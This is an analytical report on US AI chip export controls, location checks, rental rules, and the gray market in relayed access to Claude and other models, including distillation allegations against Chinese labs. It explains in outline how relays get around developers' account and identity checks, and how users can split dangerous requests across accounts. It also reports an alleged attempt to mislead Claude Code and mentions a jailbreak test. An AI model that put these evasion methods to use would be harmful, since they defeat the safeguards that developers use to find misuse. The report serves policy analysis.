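Most chip smuggling happens after a sale that looked lawful, often in a country where American officials have no police powers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) therefore relies heavily on sellers, customers and foreign governments to learn where the chips are. Chinese companies have also been able to rent restricted chips in data centers outside China, which is easier than smuggling them. The United States began restricting these rentals in November 2026.

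### BIS's budget and legal powers

The Trump administration asked Congress for $450 million to run BIS in fiscal year 2027. That money would have to pay for controls on all goods with both civilian and military uses, yet it is less than a fifth of what one Southeast Asian company spent on Super Micro servers in two years. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, judge that even this budget would leave the bureau short of resources, and they describe its technology as outdated.

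BIS has broad legal powers abroad. American export rules still apply to a chip however often it changes hands, so a foreign reseller can break them without dealing with an American. BIS can fine that reseller on its own authority. It can also put a company on its Entity List, which requires suppliers to get a license before selling it certain goods. But sending someone to prison requires an indictment by the Justice Department and, if the suspect is abroad, usually extradition. BIS also needs cooperation from foreign companies or their governments to read company records or inspect a data center.

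Nvidia and the server makers are liable for a diversion after resale only if they had "knowledge" that the reseller intended it. But a seller must ask questions if an order has warning signs, such as a quantity that doesn't fit the customer's stated needs. It also may not "self-blind", for example by telling sales staff to discourage customers from saying what the chips are for.

This standard gives sellers a reason to check their direct customers but little reason to track the chips after that. A few large distributors, including TD Synnex and Ingram Micro, supply small resellers around the world, and each resale makes it easier for the original seller to say truthfully that it didn't know. Making Nvidia liable for every resale would push it to sell only to customers it could watch, but it would also punish companies for lies they had little chance of detecting.

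BIS can't tell from its export records how many chips a customer still has. Exporters must file the details of a shipment before it leaves, and BIS can search these filings, but they only show how many chips the customer has received. The bureau requires inventory logs only from data centers with a special approved status, which report twice a year. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that export controls are based on the assumption that someone can verify who is using a chip after its sale, but don't provide a way to do it.

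### Ways to check on a chip after the sale

Avellar and Grunewald rate ten methods that the government could introduce within about a year. BIS could carry out most of them itself or leave them to exporters or independent auditors, though there is no system yet for accrediting auditors. The table shows the main methods.

| Check | Rated effectiveness | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
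| Tracing export documents | Low | Staff time, some of which software could save | Forged papers |
| Stricter customer checks | Medium | Compliance staff and ownership databases | No information after the sale |
| Video inspection | Medium | Installing cameras or guiding staff who carry one | Staged or AI-generated video |
| Site visits | High | Inspectors' time and travel | Dummy equipment |
| Random return requests | High | Shipping, spare chips and secure storage | Swapped serial numbers |
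| Location checks by signal delay | High | Under $1 million to develop, then $2.5–12.5 million a year | Only works on chips that are running and online |

The last two were not in use for export controls when Avellar and Grunewald rated them, so those ratings are predictions.

An auditor traces documents by picking some chips at random and following each one through contracts, shipping records and warehouse receipts. Avellar and Grunewald expect this to catch only smugglers of low or moderate skill. Before supplying any chips, the exporter checks the customer by searching company filings for hidden owners, which can expose a front company. But a buyer with a clean record can still resell the chips.

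Inspectors who visit a site are harder to fool, although smugglers allegedly managed it in the Super Micro case with relabeled dummy servers. Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking the identity of everyone who will meet the inspectors, looking for tampered labels and testing whether the machines work. Inspectors also need a reliable list of what should be there. Even without one, they may notice that a building is far too small for the chips its owner bought.

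But visits to declared sites can't reveal undeclared ones. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, relied heavily on such visits in Iraq and missed a secret weapons program there in the late 1980s.

Video inspection lets auditors check a data center without traveling to it. In one version, an employee walks through the data center with a camera while an auditor gives directions and makes requests that nobody could have prepared for, such as opening a particular rack or holding up a code. Real-time deepfakes could eventually defeat this. Fixed cameras are an alternative, ideally with each one in view of another so that anyone who tampers with a camera is recorded.

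To make a random return request, BIS would choose a serial number and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send that chip to a nearby American embassy or similar office. Data centers already replace faulty chips, so removing one is routine. In one group of 1,056 Nvidia chips, operators replaced about 0.45 percent a year. BIS could lend the owner a spare while it checked the original.

A few requests can expose a large diversion. Megaspeed, the Singapore company described earlier, imported at least 136,000 chips, of which Nvidia reportedly found only about 86,000. If the other 50,000 had gone to China, the chance that ten randomly chosen chips would all be accounted for is (86/136)¹⁰, or about 1 percent. But if only 5 percent of a company's chips were missing, BIS would need about 45 requests for a 90 percent chance of picking at least one missing chip.

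The method depends on a central registry of chips and their owners, which BIS would have to create. The deadline also matters, because a flight from Hong Kong to Singapore takes about four hours and a smuggler with two days' notice might be able to bring back a single chip. Requiring owners to use an established courier would make that riskier for the smuggler.

### What a fast reply proves

A location check needs no inspector. It works in three steps:

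1. A "landmark" server at a known location sends the chip an unpredictable number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends the result back.
3. The server checks the signature, which identifies the chip, and records how long the reply took.

Signals in optical fiber cover about 200 km per millisecond. In a round trip of t milliseconds, a signal can travel at most 200t km, and half of that is the return journey. The greatest possible distance between the server and the chip is therefore

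d = 200t / 2 = 100t km

A 10-millisecond round trip puts the chip within 1,000 km of the server. Which places this rules out depends on where the server is. Hong Kong is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 26 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore, and a 10-millisecond reply rules Hong Kong out. The same reply to a server in Hanoi would not rule out Shenzhen, which is less than 900 km away. With several servers, the chip must be within the distance calculated for each one.

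A slow reply is weak evidence that a chip is far away, because cables take indirect routes, networks get congested and the chip needs time to sign the number. An owner can also add delay on purpose. The check can therefore confirm that a chip is near a permitted location, but not that it is in China.

Some systems may instead estimate distance from typical delays, which is more precise but easier to fool. Public internet routes add delay, so a smuggler with a private cable could make a distant chip look closer than it is. The strict limit is safer, but radio links and some newer fibers carry signals at close to 300 km per millisecond, so an inspector would have to widen the circle from 1,000 km to 1,500 km to allow for them. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate that such checks are accurate to about 20 miles at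 best. That is enough to distinguish Singapore from China, but perhaps not from the Malaysian data centers just across the strait.

Someone could also fake the result by extracting a chip's secret key and answering from another machine, or by taking control of a landmark server and falsifying the times.

Chips in a warehouse or on a plane can't respond, and a smuggler can keep a chip offline after it arrives. Missing responses are still informative, because a customer has to explain why thousands of chips that should be running don't respond. Dummy servers couldn't have responded either. But some chips that don't respond will be broken or in storage, so someone has to investigate.

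CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from a Georgetown University research center, similarly concludes that location checks would generate leads and raise smugglers' costs. It finds the cost of the checks feasible but "non-trivial", and says people have paid too little attention to the checks' shortcomings. CSET prefers location checks to video inspections and to having owners mail chips in, whereas Avellar and Grunewald rate random returns just as highly as location checks. Both reports recommend physical inspections to follow up suspicious results.

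### Nvidia's tracking software and the bills in Congress

Nvidia already has software, called Fleet Intelligence, that uses server data and signal delays to estimate a chip's location, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Nvidia introduced it in 2025 as a free, optional tool that also monitors the health of customers' chips. On November 30, 2026, the company said it would require the software at "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. It gave no start date.

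Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 of the roughly 20 million leading AI chips worldwide, or about 0.5 percent, so the effect depends on how strictly Nvidia applies the new requirement. Nvidia also has a conflict of interest, because it may lose a customer each time it finds a diversion. CSET recommends that an independent organization certified by BIS run the servers instead.

The chip industry has resisted making such features compulsory. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements in one bill "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions that they could do the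 tracking, though they never put this in writing. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. A working prototype for the H100 and Nvidia's own product support Foster's account, at least for basic location checks.

The Chip Security Act, a bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed unanimously in March 2026, would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism for advanced chips sent abroad. The department could choose among several mechanisms, including signal-based location checks and possibly a company's own statement about where its chips are. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections, which don't have to be surprise visits, and that owners who know the date can prepare. Rehman has no legal training, but the objection is sound, since smugglers allegedly displayed the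 Super Micro dummies for an inspection they expected.

In July 2026, lawmakers moved to add this bill and two others to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. One of the two, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwells to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips. The other, the MATCH Act, would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines. China's government called the measures a threat to global supply chains, as Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*.

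Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the measures on December 3, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) that his was the last approval the three bills needed to join the package. Congress had not yet voted on the package.

On the same day, Scott's committee questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who acknowledged that smugglers are taking computers with Nvidia chips into China. Jim Banks, the senator behind the AI Overwatch Act, said that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against an earlier bill of his and now claimed to support the new one. Nvidia has changed its public position on some controls, and has asked Congress to write the new limits on rented computing into law.

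### Renting instead of smuggling

A location check can't detect a Chinese company renting a chip in Malaysia, because the chip is where it is supposed to be. The company sends data and instructions over the internet and gets the results back. Nothing passes through customs and no one needs to forge a label, so the price includes no premium for the risk of seizure or prison. The data center also gets normal support from the manufacturer.

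Companies generally treated these arrangements as legal because the export rules mainly restricted where chips went and who received them. But BIS now makes claims about the legal status of past rentals that the law firm Morrison Foerster calls contestable in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026).

Rented chips are in some ways easier to control than smuggled ones, because the data center can cut off a customer at any time and its billing records show how much computing each customer used. The United States has neither advantage with a chip smuggled into a warehouse in Shenzhen. But while the rental lasts, a Chinese company can train a model on a rented chip much as it could on its own.

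### The November 2026 rule

On November 16, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) filed a rule that covers both diversion and renting. The rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect three days later and sets out two main license requirements.

The first covers advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, where BIS considers diversion unusually likely. Smugglers had allegedly used several of these countries because shipments there did not need a license. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. BIS also threatens import restrictions and tighter licensing for countries that tolerate evasion, which gives their governments a reason to enforce a ban that otherwise mainly serves the United States.

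The second requirement applies to data centers anywhere in the world that provide a significant amount of computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo, or to those companies' foreign subsidiaries. A seller needs a license if it knows that its chips will go to such a data center. If a data center takes on these customers later, its owner or operator needs the license. BIS will decide applications case by case.

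"Significant" means more than 12 million points of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies the number of operations a chip performs per second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so it scores about 15,800. The limit is about 760 H100s, enough to run models for many customers or train a modest one. Lennart Heim estimates that developing a leading model takes 100,000 chips or more.

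A Chinese company that tried to stay below the limit by renting a little from each of many data centers would need more than 130 of them to reach 100,000 H100s. The limit also applies to the combined total of data centers networked to work as one, and a company would normally have to network them this way to train a single model. Splitting the work across separate data centers is more practical for running finished models or doing many small experiments.

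Hiding the customer's identity may be a more effective way around the rule. Smugglers already know how to set up a front company in Singapore, and a front that rents chips doesn't need a fake data center. The rule requires sellers and data centers to check for direct and indirect Chinese ownership, but they will again depend on paperwork. Avellar and Grunewald suggest auditing how much computing cloud companies provide to each customer. Software can help identify what a customer is doing. Ansari cites a system that recognized AI training with 95 percent accuracy from signs such as power use, though no one has systematically tested it on customers who try to disguise their work.

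Nvidia has begun asking neoclouds for customer lists before it allocates chips to them, according to *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026). Data centers that already served Chinese companies above the limit have until February 17, 2027 to get a license. The rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies. This exemption could become another loophole if companies can pass off other work as recommendations.

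Closing the rental route could increase smuggling, because companies that can no longer rent may turn to the black market, as some H20 buyers apparently did in 2025. China's Commerce Ministry has warned of countermeasures, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

### Do the controls help Chinese chipmakers?

Critics argue that chip controls give Chinese chipmakers a protected market. An AI company in Beijing that can't buy or rent Nvidia's chips has to use local ones, and the money it pays can fund better Chinese designs. American companies lose that money, and sales of Nvidia's H20 chip alone had brought in almost $18 billion. Nvidia still made $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in China in its latest reported quarter, according to Faisal. ASML, the Dutch company whose machines print the finest circuits, expects about 20 percent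 of this year's revenue to come from China, and the MATCH Act would put some of that at risk.

Enforcement also burdens lawful customers elsewhere. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a company that sells Nvidia systems in Malaysia, said in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) that customers who had already passed screening now face new compliance requirements. He supports stopping smugglers but worries about "vilifying an entire region." During the Cold War, most of the estimated cost of American controls came from lost sales to countries those controls didn't target.

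Supporters of the American ban can reply that China would favor its own chipmakers anyway. China restricted H20 imports after the United States had allowed the sales again. Nvidia has stopped selling licensed H200s to China and told investors not to count on any revenue there. Lifting the ban therefore might not win back many sales or take many customers from Chinese chipmakers.

Controls on chipmaking equipment, including ASML's most advanced machines, limit what Chinese factories can produce even when they have plenty of orders. Under the MATCH Act, companies such as ASML would also need American permission to service restricted machines already in China. That could reduce output at existing factories, since the machines need regular maintenance.

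The history of computing partly supports each side. West European computer makers struggled against American competitors whose products their customers could freely buy, which suggests that imports can hold back a local industry. But Soviet manufacturers faced little American competition and fell behind anyway. China has competing private companies and a huge electronics industry, so the Soviet failure is weak evidence of how China will do.

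Much of the disagreement is about timing. If the next few years of AI development matter most, delaying Chinese labs now may be worth strengthening Chinese chipmakers later. If the competition lasts for decades, that tradeoff looks worse. Location checks and other built-in controls also work only while China wants foreign chips. Ansari cites estimates that built-in meters to record how much computing a chip does would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. By then, China may rely much less on foreign chips.

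No one can observe how Chinese chipmakers would have done without the controls. But China's own limits on the H20 suggest that its push for domestic chips no longer depends much on American policy. If so, tighter controls on chips and rentals would add little to that push, while tighter controls on chipmaking equipment could slow it.

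## Resold and stolen access to closed AI models

A Chinese company can use an American AI model without having American chips, because it can send its questions over the internet to a model running on the developer's chips. The developers of Claude, GPT and Gemini bar customers in China, but resellers there offer access anyway, often for a small fraction of the official price. Smuggled chips, by contrast, cost more in China than the same chips do on the legal market.

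### How a relay works

The most detailed public account of this trade is Qian's *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*, published by ChinaTalk in May 2026. Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, uses Anthropic as the main example because it has the strictest rules. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China, and since September 2025 it has also refused to serve companies in other countries if Chinese companies own more than half of them.

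Chinese customers get around these rules with relays, which they call "transfer stations". A relay is a server outside China that passes messages in both directions:

1. The customer's software sends a request to the relay instead of to Anthropic.
2. The relay forwards the request through an account that appears to belong to someone in a permitted country.
3. Claude's answer goes to the relay, which sends it on to the customer.

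The customer pays the relay in yuan through WeChat or Alipay, so he doesn't need a foreign bank card.

Relay operators depend on suppliers who register or buy accounts in bulk, provide foreign phone numbers and payment cards, or study Anthropic's software to see how it detects relays. Their customers include individual programmers, companies, app makers and smaller resellers, who sell access on the shopping site Taobao. Most people in the trade do only one or two of these jobs and never deal with the rest. When Anthropic closes a relay's accounts, the suppliers and customers remain, and Qian says a new relay can be running within hours.

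Relays advertise openly on sites such as GitHub and Telegram. The Information's *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* describes an ordinary office building in Beijing where, according to one occupant, six of the roughly 30 tenants sell access to American models.

The trade is partly a gray market and partly a black one. Resale breaches the developers' terms of service, which are a contract. But China also requires AI services to register and pass a security assessment, and a relay that skips these steps is illegal there. Small relays usually go unpunished, though Qian says the risk grows with the size of the business.

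### Why resold access is so cheap

Developers charge API customers by the token, a piece of text about as long as a short word. Relays commonly charge one yuan, or about 14 US cents, for tokens that officially cost a dollar. Qian puts the usual discount at 70 to 90 percent. In October, the Korean columnist 안 (2026) also put the price at 10 percent of the official one in *중국의 토큰 그레이마켓...미국AI 정가 10%에 판매*, so the lowest prices seem to have lasted.

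A chip smuggler usually has to pay close to the legal price for each chip, but relay operators pay far less than the official token price because developers sell the same product at several prices. New accounts come with $5 of free credit. Universities and large companies get discounts, and some customers resell what they don't use. Anthropic also sells a $200 monthly subscription that allows far more use than $200 would buy by the token, and a relay can split it among several customers.

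The break-even formula shows why closing accounts can raise a relay's price without ending the discount. In an invented example, a relay gets $2,000 worth of use, at official token prices, out of each $200 subscription, so it pays 10 cents for each dollar's worth. Handling adds 2 cents. If Anthropic closes accounts so quickly that the relay loses half of the use it paid for, the break-even price is $0.12 / 0.5, or 24 cents per dollar's worth. If the relay lost 80 percent, the price would be 60 cents. Anthropic would have to stop 88 percent of the resold use before the break-even price reached the official one.

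Other relays may pay almost nothing because their suppliers open accounts with stolen or fraudulent cards. Qian couldn't establish how common this is.

A relay can also cheat its customers by answering with a cheaper model than the one they ordered, or by making them use more tokens. Developers normally charge much less to process text that a customer has recently sent, but that discount disappears if the relay keeps switching accounts. The customer then pays full price for the same text each time it is sent. Some of this waste is a side effect of avoiding detection, and nobody outside the relay can tell how much is deliberate.

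Finally, relay operators may also earn money by selling users' conversations. Every request and answer passes through the relay's server, and a programmer's session may include company code, the model's attempts to fix it and a note of which fix worked. AI developers could use such records as training data. Several Chinese developers have said that cheap access mainly serves to attract customers and that the real profit comes from selling the records.

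Qian thinks relays could offer the lowest prices, 5 to 10 percent of the official ones, only by selling this data, but free credits and stolen cards could also explain those prices. Collections of Claude's answers circulate on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, but their origin is unclear, so relays may not have supplied them. Qian writes in one passage that relay users' data "demonstrably" enters other markets, but in another calls systematic sales unverified, which fits the evidence better.

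### Identity checks and stolen accounts

Anthropic has long required a phone number, a foreign card and a matching billing address. In April 2026, it began asking some users for a government photo ID and a live selfie, which Qian says no other major consumer AI company had done.

Suppliers have responded by using forged documents and AI-generated faces, or by recruiting people in poorer countries to pass the checks. Qian's account of the recruiting comes from informal conversations and desk research, but a similar trade already existed. When the Worldcoin project began verifying people by scanning their irises, dealers sold scans from Cambodia and Kenya for less than $30. People who sell their identity this way risk having it used to open a bank account or commit fraud.

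Identity checks work much better if the developer also detects misuse quickly. If a relay pays $30 for a verified identity and the account lasts long enough to supply $2,000 worth of use, the check adds only 1.5 cents to the relay's cost for each dollar of use. If Anthropic closes the account after $100 worth of use, the check adds 30 cents per dollar.

Criminals can avoid the checks by taking over an account whose owner has already passed them. In September 2026, Google's analysts reported a criminal trade in stolen AI accounts. A stolen account can be worth more than a new one because its history looks normal, and the rightful owner may have to pay the bill.

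Limiting a model to a short list of approved customers doesn't fully prevent unauthorized access. Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organizations because of its hacking ability, but unauthorized users gained access to it in April 2026. A developer can watch a few dozen customers more closely than millions, but each approved customer may have many employees and contractors who can use the model.

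### Do customers get the model they pay for?

A relay's customers see only the answer, so they have to trust the operator about which model wrote it. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) at CISPA, a German information security center, tested these operators' claims in *Real Money, Fake Models*, which calls the services "shadow APIs". They started with papers accepted at two large AI conferences in 2024 and found 92 whose published code used a commercial language model. Of these, 21 used a shadow API. They then searched GitHub for other projects using the same services and found more services in those projects' code.

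The search turned up 17 services used in 187 research papers, 116 of which had been accepted by journals or conferences. Most of the papers' authors worked in places where developers restrict access, such as China. Fifteen of the services were run by people who didn't clearly identify themselves, and four had shut down by the end of the study.

Zhang and colleagues tested eight models on each of three popular services in late 2025. To identify a model, they sent it chosen questions and compared its answers with those of known models. The table shows the closest match for each of the 24 combinations. The services also sold DeepSeek models, which are Chinese.

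| Model ordered | Service A | Service E | Service H |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | Correct | Qwen2.5-7B |
| GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B | GLM-4-9B | Correct |
| GPT-5-mini | Correct | Correct | GPT-5 |
| Gemini-2.0-flash | Gemini-2.5-flash | Gemini-2.5-flash | Correct |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Gemini-2.5-pro | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| DeepSeek-Chat | DeepSeek-V3-0324 | Correct | Gemma-2-9B |
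| DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Chat | Correct | DeepSeek-Chat |

Eleven of the 24 services failed the identity test. Another three matched the right model but gave answers unusually far from its normal ones. When Zhang and colleagues tried the method on models they ran themselves, an honest service failed only 3 percent of the time. At that rate, 24 honest services would produce about one failure, so chance can't explain eleven failures.

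But a failed test doesn't always mean the customer got a worse model. Six of the eleven matched a weaker model than the one ordered, such as the small open-weight model GLM-4-9B instead of GPT-5. The other five matched a larger or newer model, or a different version of the one ordered. A reseller gains nothing by secretly supplying GPT-5 to someone who ordered GPT-5-mini, so some of these results may reflect careless routing or errors in the test.

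The GLM-4-9B result is also puzzling. On a hard mathematics test, the two services' "GPT-5" scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the real one, much better than expected from such a small model. The services may have sent only some requests to GPT-5, or the identification of GLM-4-9B as the substitute may be wrong.

In the audit, Gemini-2.5-flash answered 83.82 percent of the questions on a medical exam correctly through Google's official API, but only about 37 percent through the three services. The researchers tested these three services, not all 17 as Qian says. All three passed the identity test for this model, although Qian cites the exam result as evidence of model swapping. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the services supplied the real Gemini but reduced how much it reasoned before answering, which would save money. All three services got nearly the same score, so they may also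 have shared a supplier.

The difference affects researchers as well as patients. One test used a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get a model to answer harmful requests. On a scale where higher scores mean more harmful answers, Gemini-2.5-flash scored 0.90 through the official API and about 0.67 through the services. A researcher who tested it through one of the services would have judged the model safer than it was.

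Across the 24 combinations, a service's price didn't predict how much accuracy its customers lost, although the sample is small. In the three examples of suspect pricing that Zhang and colleagues give, the service charged between one and about seven times the official price, so substitution added to the reseller's profit instead of funding a discount.

Darknet markets deal with cheating through escrow and ratings, but those depend on buyers noticing the cheating. Websites that test relays have begun to appear, and some relays now display badges that label their models as genuine. However, a relay can still switch models after passing a test.

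### How access becomes a partial copy

A customer who only wants help with programming has to keep paying for access. An AI developer can use the same access to improve a model of its own. This is called distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another so that it acquires some of the other's abilities. It typically works like this:

1. The developer collects many prompts in an area where its own model is weak, such as programming or law.
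2. It sends them to the stronger model and saves the answers, with the reasoning behind them if it can get it.
3. It throws out the bad answers.
4. It trains its own model to give similar answers to the same prompts.

The result is only a partial copy. The developer doesn't get the stronger model's weights and still needs a capable model to start with, plus enough chips to train and run it. Its model improves mainly in the areas the prompts cover.

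Distillation is also an ordinary research technique. Companies routinely distill their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. Meta said it had used distillation to train Muse Glimmer, an open-weight model it released in August 2026. The dispute is over distilling a competitor's model without permission.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, few enough that a single account might not stand out. Google and OpenAI made similar complaints the same month. *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* (Uren, 2026) reports that Google described one campaign of 100,000 queries to Gemini.

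If each answer in the 16 million exchanges were 1,000 tokens long, the answers would total 16 billion tokens. Developers first train leading models on trillions of tokens, so this would be far too little to build one from scratch, but it could be plenty for improving particular skills. At GPT-5's official price of $10 per million output tokens, the answers would cost about $160,000. Even if they were ten times as long, a company that can afford to train a leading model could pay full price, so it needs the relays more for access than for the discount.

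According to *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026), Anthropic told the US Senate in June that Alibaba had used about 25,000 fraudulent accounts in what Anthropic called the "largest known distillation attack" on its models.

### The September 2026 advisory

The most detailed accusations so far came on September 8, 2026, from the U.S. National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect American computer networks. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names six companies and says the Chinese government was probably aware of what they were doing.

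| Company | American models it allegedly distilled | Period |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 12 models, from the Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok families | Since late 2024 |
| Moonshot AI | 18 models, including Claude Fable 5 | Since mid-2025 |
| Alibaba | Claude models and GPT-5 | Late 2025 |
| MiniMax | Claude and Gemini models | Late 2025 |
| StepFun | Claude and GPT-5 models | Late 2025 to early 2026 |
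| Z.AI | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus | By mid-2026 |

According to the agencies, the companies spread their requests across official APIs, cloud companies, services that combine many models, and relays. If one route stopped working, their software switched to another. They also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. MiniMax allegedly tried to convince Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, that it was a MiniMax product.

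The agencies conclude that distillation is "the core—not merely a supplement" of how these companies develop AI. The evidence for that is weaker than the evidence that distillation took place. Uren points out that DeepSeek's V4 model came out late because the company tried and failed to train it on Chinese chips. If DeepSeek could have gotten most of what it needed from Claude's answers, a lack of chips wouldn't have delayed it so badly.

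Some details in the advisory are also hard to reconcile. It says DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and other models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after DeepSeek released the first versions of R1 and V3. The agencies may have meant later versions, but the dates still wouldn't quite match. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that anyone can download, so Moonshot wouldn't have needed to evade controls to use it.

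The advisory's criticism of DeepSeek's reported cost is more convincing. DeepSeek became famous partly for saying it had trained a model for $5.6 million. The agencies call this figure misleading because it leaves out what the company spent on distilled data. If DeepSeek did distill American models, its low costs depended partly on money that American companies had already spent.

### How China and the companies replied

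None of the six companies is known to have answered the advisory's specific claims in the days after its release. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to the Associated Press (2026). Two days after the release, Stan (2026) noted in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* that neither the companies nor China's foreign ministry had publicly disputed the details about particular models.

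According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations groundless and said distillation was a common and neutral technique. It said some American companies had disclosed distilling many Chinese models, and that China would take countermeasures if the United States used the issue to suppress Chinese companies. The ministry had made a similar statement in July. CSET's translation, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States*, notes that the ministry denied any distillation of American models while also arguing that distillation is widespread in both countries.

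In the July dispute, Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, accused Moonshot of using Claude Fable 5 to develop Kimi K3. The one specific reply came from Randy Xia, a Moonshot employee. He said Fable came out on July 1 and K3 on July 15, and joked that training a leading model in 15 days would be a Guinness record, according to Wallstreetcn's *白宫高官指控Kimi"偷师"Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*.

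Xia's timeline makes it very unlikely that Moonshot built most of K3 from Fable's answers, but it doesn't rule out a smaller role for them. Fable first launched on June 9, and developers can add distilled data in the last weeks of training. Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* that outside researchers also pointed to the lack of public evidence and to K3's own technical innovations. Those innovations don't rule out distillation, since a developer can do both.

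*The AI Model Distillation Paradox* (Klaassen, 2026) also argues that the US government applies a double standard when it calls it fair use for American companies to train on the world's writing but a malicious attack for Chinese companies to train on American models' outputs. One relevant difference is that the Chinese companies allegedly used false accounts to get data from a service that had refused to sell to them, whereas anyone can read a public web page. But this difference supports a complaint about fraud better than a claim that developers own what their models write.

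### Who uses the relays

The American government describes the relays mainly as a tool of Chinese AI labs. In an April 2026 memo, the White House said that foreign groups were using "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" to distill American models. Qian disagrees, arguing that most customers are students, professors, programmers and hobbyists who want a better model at a lower price, and that the labs are a small part of a trade that would exist without them.

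The CISPA audit supports Qian on one point, because those 187 papers mostly used the services for ordinary research. Qian also notes that Singapore, which has fewer people than New York City, had the world's highest use of Claude per person in April 2026. Some of that use probably comes from Chinese users connecting through Singapore, though the city also has many legitimate customers.

Both accounts can be right, because Qian is counting customers and the government is concerned with how much data the labs extract. A relay could have a thousand programmers as customers and still get most of its requests from one lab. No one has published figures on how the traffic divides between the two groups.

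The distinction matters less if relays do sell their records, because a lab could then buy thousands of programmers' conversations with Claude without sending any requests itself. Anthropic would see only programmers doing ordinary work, so looking for suspicious prompts wouldn't help.

Relays also make dangerous users harder to find. Developers watch for people who ask for help with weapons or cyberattacks and close their accounts. When such a request comes through a relay, the developer sees only the relay's account. Someone could also split a dangerous project into harmless-looking questions and send them through several accounts. Qian points out that a terrorist could use the same methods as a student in Shanghai who only wants help with code.

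### What the law can do

American companies have mostly lobbied the government about distillation instead of suing over it. A Chinese intellectual property specialist told Caixin Global (2026) that this is because neither American nor Chinese law clearly defines distillation. The companies' terms of service forbid it, but a court judgment for breach of contract is of little use against a defendant in China using a false name.

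Going after the resellers may be more promising. In *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Lawfare, November 2026), Feldman calls their trade illegal and argues that the US government already has the tools to pursue them. The strongest cases would involve stolen cards and false identities, because prosecutors wouldn't have to show that distillation is illegal. Relays that share honestly purchased subscriptions would be harder to prosecute, since their main violation is breach of contract.

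American authorities may also struggle to reach a relay they have legal power over, because its operator and customers are typically in China and its payments go through Chinese apps. But its servers and accounts are outside China, and it may advertise on GitHub, which Microsoft owns. The authorities could go after these, and after suppliers in countries that cooperate. Closing one relay would probably achieve little if another can open within hours. As with darknet markets, arresting a few large suppliers might do more, although no one has shown that a few suppliers provide most of the accounts.

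China could close relays more easily, because they already break its registration rules. Qian says the government isn't especially motivated to do so, which makes this another one-sided ban.

The White House has so far focused on working with AI companies. In an April memo, it promised to share information with them, help them coordinate and explore ways to punish those responsible. In a June memorandum, the president told agencies to partner with AI companies against distillation. Uren doubted that the April measures would stop Chinese labs and also argued for tighter chip controls, since a lab needs chips to use distilled data.

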